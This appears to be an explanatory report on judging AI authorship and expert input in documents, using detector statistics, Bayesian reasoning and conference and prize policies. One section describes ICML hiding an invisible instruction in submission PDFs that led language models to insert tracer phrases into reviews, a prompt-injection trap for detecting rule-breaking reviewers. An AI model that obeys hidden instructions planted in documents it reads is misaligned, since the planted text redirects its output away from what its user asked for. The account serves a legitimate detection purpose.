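Many authors don't disclose that they used AI. In the 2025 study of American newspapers, only five of 100 articles flagged by Pangram disclosed AI use. In the admissions-essay study, more than half of applicants in the 2025 cycle had an essay flagged, even though the programme banned AI. Both figures depend on detectors, and neither covers expert reports, but they suggest that a missing disclosure is very weak evidence that an author didn't use AI.

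Honest statements can also be wrong. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then write a sentence about each. They used a chatbot for some ideas and some sentences. A week later, the researchers asked the participants where each idea had come from.

| How they got the idea | How they wrote the sentence | Remembered the source of the idea correctly |
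|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92% |
| Alone | With chatbot | 64% |
| With chatbot | With chatbot | 79% |
| With chatbot | Alone | 38% |

Participants in the last row were in a similar position to the clerk who gets a policy's contents from a model and writes them up himself. They were wrong more often than right, yet their average confidence was 80 out of 100, and hardly any higher when they were right. An engineer would probably remember measuring a closing level better than these volunteers remembered a three-word idea. Even so, a false statement about who thought of something isn't proof of a lie. Authors should write disclosures as they work, and interviewers will learn more by asking for reasons they can check than by asking whose idea something was.

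### Contacting the listed experts

If a document names its contributors, the assessor should contact them directly, using contact details from their employer's website rather than the document. The assessor can ask which version they saw, what they advised, whether they agreed to be named, and whether the authors followed their advice. A named expert may have read only one chapter of an early draft or opposed the final recommendation. Checks like this can reveal a lot, as the *Financial Times* found with KPMG's report on AI agents. A failure to reply proves nothing, since experts are busy and some have signed confidentiality agreements.

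### The AI Act's exemption for reviewed text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, described earlier, gives some publishers a reason to have a person review AI-generated text. Such text on matters of public interest is exempt from labelling if it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

In its guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) sets a stricter standard for reviewers than the Act does. Reviewers must have "relevant knowledge and professional judgement", examine the substance deliberately and check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval don't count as human review. If AI makes any substantive change after the review, the exemption no longer applies.

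Editorial control, an alternative to human review, requires an editor who can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, but the guidelines don't require that editor to be a specialist. If the town were in the EU and published its AI-generated flood policy without a label, a drainage engineer might have reviewed it, an editor might have approved it after having its facts checked, or the council might have broken the rule. Many documents fall outside the rule, including internal papers and a consultant's advice to a client on regulatory compliance. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* also says that text generated before 2 August 2026 needs no label.

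Under the voluntary code of practice that the European Commission (2026) published in June, media organisations can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories need a written policy that gives the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and an overview of the staff and procedures they use for review, but they don't have to document the review of each text.

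An assessor who asks for proof that somebody reviewed the flood policy may therefore find no record, even if the council has followed the code. But signatories must publish contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility, so the assessor can ask that person who reviewed the policy, which facts they checked and whether AI changed anything afterwards. Signatories may record more than the code requires. The council could answer most of those questions with a one-page note, written on the day of the review, that lists the reviewer, the version, the closing levels checked and the gauge records used.

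## Weighing the evidence and reaching a finding

After the interview, the council may have a detector's label, a list of references that don't exist and an engineer's convincing explanation of her closing levels. The invented references are evidence against expert input, while the explanation is evidence for it. The assessor can combine all the evidence using Bayes' theorem if they can estimate how common expert input was to begin with and how strongly each piece of evidence points towards or away from it.

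### What a flag means

How likely a flagged policy is to be AI-written depends on the base rate as well as on the detector's error rates. Schnell imagines 10,000 essays, of which 1% are AI-written, and a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 95 of the 100 AI-written essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are right. If half of the essays are AI-written, the same detector flags 4,750 AI-written essays and 250 human ones, and 95% of its flags are right.

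The 16% figure is based on a much higher false-positive rate than the best detectors now have, so it isn't a strong reason never to act on a flag. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram 3.3.2 wrongly flagged 0.02% of human abstracts, or one in 5,000. A detector with that rate would flag about two of Schnell's 9,900 human essays, and 98% of its flags would be right even with a base rate of 1%. The table shows the share of flags that are right if the detection rate is 95%.

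| Share of documents that are AI-written | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.02% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 98% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.98% |

The last column needs some caution because the error rate is estimated from a single error. Nakajima and Mizuno's 95% confidence interval has an upper limit of 0.11%. At that rate, 90% of flags would be correct if the base rate were 1%. The error rate could also be higher for council policies than for scientific abstracts.

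A flag can be strong evidence that a document is AI-written even if the detector misses most AI text. Suppose a detector catches only 20% of AI documents, roughly the share Pangram 3.3.2 caught among Muse-Glimmer's abstracts. If 1% of all documents are AI-written and the detector wrongly flags 0.02% of the human-written ones, 91% of its flags would still be right. Misses affect the reliability of a "human" label more. If half of the documents are AI-written, a "human" label is right 95% of the time when the detector catches 95% of AI documents, but only 56% of the time when it catches 20%.

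The base-rate objection is a decisive reason not to rely on a poor detector, but it has little force if the detector is good. Even when a detector correctly flags the text as AI-generated, the engineer may have dictated the closing levels.

### Likelihood ratios

To bring in other evidence, it is easier to work with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each piece of evidence then has a likelihood ratio:

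likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if an expert contributed ÷ probability of the evidence if no expert did

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 favours expert input, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The assessor converts odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds. The same method works for other questions, such as whether a model wrote an essay. Schnell's flag has a ratio of 95 ÷ 5, or 19, for that question. With a 1% base rate, the odds start at 1 to 99, and multiplying by 19 gives odds of 0.19, which is a probability of 16% again.

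### A policy with two named experts

Suppose the flood policy's title page lists the town's drainage engineer and an outside hydrologist among its drafters. The assessor wants to know whether either of them contributed to the policy's substance. The figures below are assumptions, and a real assessor would have to defend each one.

| Evidence | Probability if an expert contributed | Probability if none did | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance of expert input |
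|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1.5 | 60% |
| A detector labels the prose AI | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | 1.33 | 57% |
| Several references are invented | 2% | 20% | 0.1 | 0.13 | 12% |
| The engineer gives a convincing interview | 90% | 15% | 6 | 0.8 | 44% |

At starting odds of 1.5, the assessor expects 60 of every 100 policies with named experts to reflect real input from them. The detector's label barely changes this, because the assessor assumes that most councils now have a model write their policies whether or not an expert is involved. The invented references have the largest effect, using the same assumed figures as the earlier example of a clean reference list. The interview then reverses most of that effect. The final odds are 1.5 × 0.89 × 0.1 × 6, or about 0.8, regardless of the order in which the assessor considers the evidence.

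A result of 44% may look precise, but other reasonable assumptions give very different answers.

| Change to the assumptions | Chance of expert input |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Only a third of such policies have real expert input | 21% |
| Four-fifths of them do | 68% |
| Experts at this council seldom use AI, so the label has a ratio of 0.5 | 31% |
| The clerk usually adds the references after the experts have finished, so they have a ratio of 0.3 | 71% |
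| The engineer had a week to study the policy, so the interview has a ratio of 2 | 21% |
| She also solved a new problem on the spot, so the interview has a ratio of 20 | 73% |

The table is more useful than any single answer in it because it shows what to find out next. Learning who added the references, and when, could raise the estimate from 44% to 71%, whereas running another detector could hardly change it.

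If all the invented references are in the introduction and the interview was about the underpass chapter, the assessor could also estimate a separate probability for each part, which would be more useful than one for the whole policy. For the underpass chapter, the assessor might leave out the references, which gives odds of 1.5 × 0.89 × 6, or about 8 to 1, and an 89% chance of expert input. The interview provides no evidence about the introduction, so the chance there stays at 12%. The council could then adopt the closing levels with some confidence and have somebody rewrite the introduction.

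### Evidence with a common cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each ratio takes account of the evidence already counted. Suppose two detectors each have a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate, and both flag a document. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two flags together give a likelihood ratio of 19 × 19, or 361, in favour of AI wording. With a 1% base rate, that gives a 78% chance that a model wrote the document.

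But the same formal prose may mislead both detectors. Of 1,000 human-written policies, the first detector flags 50. If the second flags 40 of those same 50, both flag 4% of human policies, rather than the 0.25% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The combined ratio is then about 23, and the chance of AI wording is 19%. One flag alone gave 16%, so the second flag raises the chance by only three percentage points.

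Invented references raise the same problem. If the clerk asked a chatbot for five references in one request and all five were invented, the assessor should treat them as one piece of evidence. Multiplying by 0.1 for each reference would cut the odds of expert input by a factor of 100,000 because of one careless act. Similarly, an engineer's emails and her interview are not fully independent if she reread the emails just before the interview.

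If the council investigated the policy because a detector had flagged it, and the assessor's 60% is an estimate for flagged policies, the starting odds already include the flag, so the assessor has to remove it from the table to avoid counting it twice. For each new item, the assessor should ask how much more likely it is under one explanation than the other, given everything already on the list.

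### A conference that relied on scores

Few institutions write down likelihood ratios, but their rules determine which evidence is enough. The position-paper track at NeurIPS 2026, which publishes arguments about machine learning, required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. The track's chairs enforced this with Pangram 3.3.2, a detector that scores each paper by the share of its passages labeled AI-generated (NeurIPS, 2026). At the default setting, 273 of the 969 submissions scored 100%.

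The chairs worried that passages of 250 to 350 words were so long that a little AI text could tip a whole passage over the threshold. They therefore switched to passages of about 100 words, which made the detector less sensitive. Of ten papers that ChatGPT had written for the test, all scored at least 0.7 but only seven reached 0.9. They then used these thresholds:

| Score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
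|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.9 | None | Rejected, normally without appeal | 77 |
| At least 0.8 | An author had several sole-authored submissions, at least one of them above this threshold, or another rejected paper | Rejected, normally without appeal | 79 |
| At least 0.5 | The author declared no AI use, or made no declaration | Rejected, normally without appeal | 22 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | None | Rejected unless the author supplied evidence | 123 |

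The first three rows add up to the 178 rejections mentioned earlier, or 18.4% of submissions.

The chairs tested Pangram for false positives on 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, and none scored even 0.5. That is reassuring, but with only 159 papers, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.9%, or about 18 of the 969 papers if people had written them all. The chairs also tried 12 ways of using AI on ten short passages, which is a very small sample. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones. In the test by Karr and colleagues, an earlier version of Pangram flagged nearly two-thirds of the abstracts that a model had improved, but at a threshold of 0.5, while NeurIPS counted only passages that scored at least 0.75.

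Some of the further conditions add less evidence than they seem to. If the detector is right, an author who declares no AI use and has a score of 0.5 has made a false statement. But an honest author would make the same declaration, so the declaration can't make the detector's result more credible. An author's other papers are better evidence, unless the detector misclassifies that person's style, in which case it will misclassify all of them.

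The 123 authors in the last row could save their papers with an online version history. They had to identify a version from before the AI edits that already contained the substance, another from just after the edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its work. The chairs used the score to decide whom to question, and meant the records to show whose ideas the paper contained. They said they would consider equivalent evidence, but the policy they had given authors did not mention keeping a version history, and someone who wrote offline might not have one.

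### A trap for reviewers

ICML, another machine-learning conference, used much stronger evidence against reviewers in 2026. It banned some reviewers from using language models, but only those who had chosen that policy or said they would accept either of the two policies. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers caught people who broke the ban. They hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission telling a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs. A person reading the PDF would not see the instruction, so a review with both phrases had almost certainly come from a model.

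The organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews, and a person checked each one. They estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. To keep that chance so low, they accepted a method that missed many cases. Models didn't always follow the instruction, and any reviewer who knew about it could get round it.

The organisers deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers by 398 of the reviewers, who had been reviewing in return for submitting their own work. According to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* page, such a breach can lead to the rejection of every submission on which the reviewer is an author, "regardless of the merit of the submission", so co-authors who had done nothing wrong could have a paper rejected too. The evidence was excellent, but evidence against one person doesn't by itself justify penalising another. ICML presumably accepted the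 harm to innocent co-authors because the rule gives every co-author a reason to care how the others review.

### Two literary prizes

Prize organisers have disagreed with AI detectors. In May 2026 readers accused Jamir Nazir, a Trinidadian writer, of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove", the Caribbean regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Literary Hub's *A prize-winning story published in Granta was (very likely) written by AI* called the evidence strong. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that somebody ran the detector Pangram on every winning story since 2012, and it flagged three, including Nazir's, as involving at least some AI.

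The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, at first relied on its writers' word. Its director-general wrote in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (Farook, 2026) that giving unpublished fiction to a detector would raise problems of consent and ownership, and that the prize "must operate on the principle of trust". A month later, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026) reported that the Foundation had questioned all the regional winners, had examined drafts, time-stamped files and notes, and was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Nazir then won the overall prize from 7,806 entries, according to *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (Repeating Islands, 2026). *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize.

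The Caine Prize for African Writing faced a similar accusation in October. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had labelled all of Simbarashe Kundizeza's winning story AI-generated except an excerpt from another writer's poem (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*). Some people on social media asked whether such accusations unfairly target Black authors. The Caine Prize had an independent forensic investigator analyse the metadata of the author's drafts. The review found four Word documents and up to 27 hours of writing and editing. It also included interviews with the author, the judges and the story's first publisher, and it upheld the award.

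An invented case shows why people can disagree about evidence like this. Suppose 1% of a prize's winning stories are AI-written, and a detector that catches 95% of AI-written stories flags one of the winners. The author then produces drafts that an honest writer would be ten times as likely to have as a dishonest one.

| False-positive rate on such fiction | Chance of AI writing after the flag | Chance after the drafts |
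|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 98% | 83% |
| 0.5% | 66% | 16% |

The higher rate is close to Pangram 3.3's rate on human poetry. The conclusion therefore depends on how often the detector misclassifies that kind of fiction and how easily somebody could fake the drafts. Neither prize's announcement includes an estimate of either figure, so these numbers can't be applied to Nazir or Kundizeza, whom the prizes cleared.

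### Rules about content and responsibility

Other rules depend less on proving who wrote a text. In March 2026 English Wikipedia's editors banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles, except to copy-edit one's own writing or translate from another language's Wikipedia. The ban covers wording, so a specialist who dictates a paragraph to a model breaks it, while someone who rewrites a model's ideas by hand may not. But the editors hold that model-written text often breaks their content rules, and they usually delete it, which is easy to reverse if they are wrong. Since September, Wikipedia's editing software has also warned people who paste in text containing a chatbot's metadata, and a mistaken warning does the writer very little harm.

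ICLR, a third machine-learning conference, focuses more on what AI contributed. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose several kinds of AI help, including help with hypotheses, proofs, research methods and the interpretation of results. It only recommends disclosing help with drafting or editing. The policy does not separate ideas from wording perfectly, since disclosing help with brainstorming is also optional and disclosing help with translation is required. Authors are responsible for everything they submit, and a substantial falsehood generated by a model can lead to rejection.

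The previous year, ICLR used detectors to choose which papers its area chairs should examine. It acted only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as invented references or false claims. Under this process, a detector's false positive takes up some of a chair's time but doesn't harm the author.

### Whether a score may decide a case

The NeurIPS chairs defend acting on scores largely because of the volume of papers. Careful and careless users of AI often submit papers that look the same, and the chairs argue that the research community shouldn't have to do the work of telling them apart. With so many papers that seemed to break the rule, they did not think authors' declarations were enough. Their rule was also about wording, which Pangram measures. A good detector probably makes fewer mistakes about wording than the chairs would by reading, and it applies the same standard to everyone.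 The chairs also reduced the privacy problem that troubled the Commonwealth Foundation by getting Pangram to agree not to keep the papers.

One argument against relying on a detector score is that it can't show whether someone broke the rules. Schnell describes a chain of four claims: "this text resembles AI writing", "a model wrote it", "this person used AI" and "this person broke the rules". A detector can support the first two at most. The others need further evidence, such as what the rules allowed and which author did what. An accused author also can't question a score, and a detector with a low average rate of false positives may still regularly misclassify a particular person's writing. Farook and the Caine Prize both accept that detectors can be useful indicators, but not that they are conclusive on their own.

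Judging a paper on its merits would avoid the argument over who wrote it, because editors can reject a bad paper without a finding on authorship. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Munger (2026) writes that journals asked him to review three largely or substantially AI-generated papers in two months. The required disclosures were missing or incomplete, and the editors declined to act when he told them. But judging a paper on its merits requires someone to read it first, and the NeurIPS chairs were trying to avoid that work.

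ICLR has tried to limit that problem without accusing anyone. For 2027 it allows each author at most 20 submissions, of which at most one may lack an author qualified to review. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no such author. It rejected a quarter of those without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. ICLR admits that the limits will hurt some researchers with good papers and may tempt qualified reviewers to sell or give away their names as co-authors.

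A score can reasonably decide a case if the rule is about wording, the detector has passed a test on the same kind of document, and a mistake does little harm or is easy to reverse. NeurIPS met the first condition and partly met the second, but it rejected 178 papers with hardly any chance of appeal, so a mistake would have been harmful to the authors and hard to reverse. It would have been fairer to give all 178 the chance that the other 123 got. No score for wording should decide whether a document reflects expert input.

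### Wording the finding

A finding should claim no more than the evidence supports, and it should treat the source of the words, the source of the ideas and the checking as separate questions. The Caine Prize kept to what its review turned up when it reported that it "found no evidence" of AI writing. The Commonwealth Foundation made a stronger claim, that AI "was not used," which drafts and interviews can seldom prove. Agarwal and colleagues similarly limited their claims, stating that they were judging neither the quality of the flagged reviews nor the reviewers' intentions.

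For the flood policy, the council could use wordings like these:

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can find reference 14, and the author has no copy. | "We could not find reference 14, and the author could not supply it." | "AI invented reference 14." |
| A detector that flagged none of 300 old policies gives chapters 1 to 3 a clear "AI" label. | "A model very probably wrote most of the wording of chapters 1 to 3." | "No expert worked on chapters 1 to 3." |
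| The evidence in the worked case gives a 44% chance of expert input. | "The evidence does not settle whether an expert contributed to the policy as a whole." | "The policy is 44% expert." |
| The engineer explains the underpass rules well, and dated emails show her proposing them. | "The engineer supplied the underpass rules and can explain them." | "An expert approved the policy." |
| The hydrologist hasn't replied, and the council has no comments from her. | "We found no record that the hydrologist reviewed the policy." | "The hydrologist did not review the policy." |

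Before writing the finding, the assessor should decide what "probably" and "very probably" mean, for example above 70% and above 95%, and tell the reader these thresholds. It also helps to say what would change the conclusion, which in the worked case could be a dated draft showing that someone added the references after the experts had finished.

### How sure the council needs to be

The evidence needed for a decision depends on the harm of getting it wrong. Acting makes sense when the probability that the suspicion is right exceeds this threshold:

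threshold = harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + harm of wrongly doing nothing)

In the worked case there is a 56% chance that no expert contributed. The table gives assumed values for how the two harms compare.

| Possible action | Harm of acting wrongly, compared with wrongly doing nothing | Threshold | Justified at 56%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a specialist to recheck the closing levels | One-fiftieth | 2% | Yes |
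| Ask for drafts before accepting the policy | One-quarter | 20% | Yes |
| Take the experts' names off the title page | 4 times | 80% | No |
| Discipline the clerk for a false claim | 19 times | 95% | No |

Even a small doubt about the closing level justifies a recheck, because an unnecessary one costs a day's fees but a wrong level could drown somebody. For essays and book prizes, by contrast, Desai and colleagues consider a false accusation far worse than a missed AI text. A high probability that no expert contributed is not enough to discipline the clerk, because he may have honestly believed that the engineer had read the draft.

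Who has to produce the evidence should also depend on the stakes. If authors want a council to rely on their claim that experts helped, the council can fairly expect them to support it, which is easy if they were told at the start which records to keep. But a council that accuses somebody of deception should have to prove it, and a missing draft shouldn't count as proof. On the evidence in the worked case, the council should pay for the recheck, ask for the drafts and take no action against the clerk.
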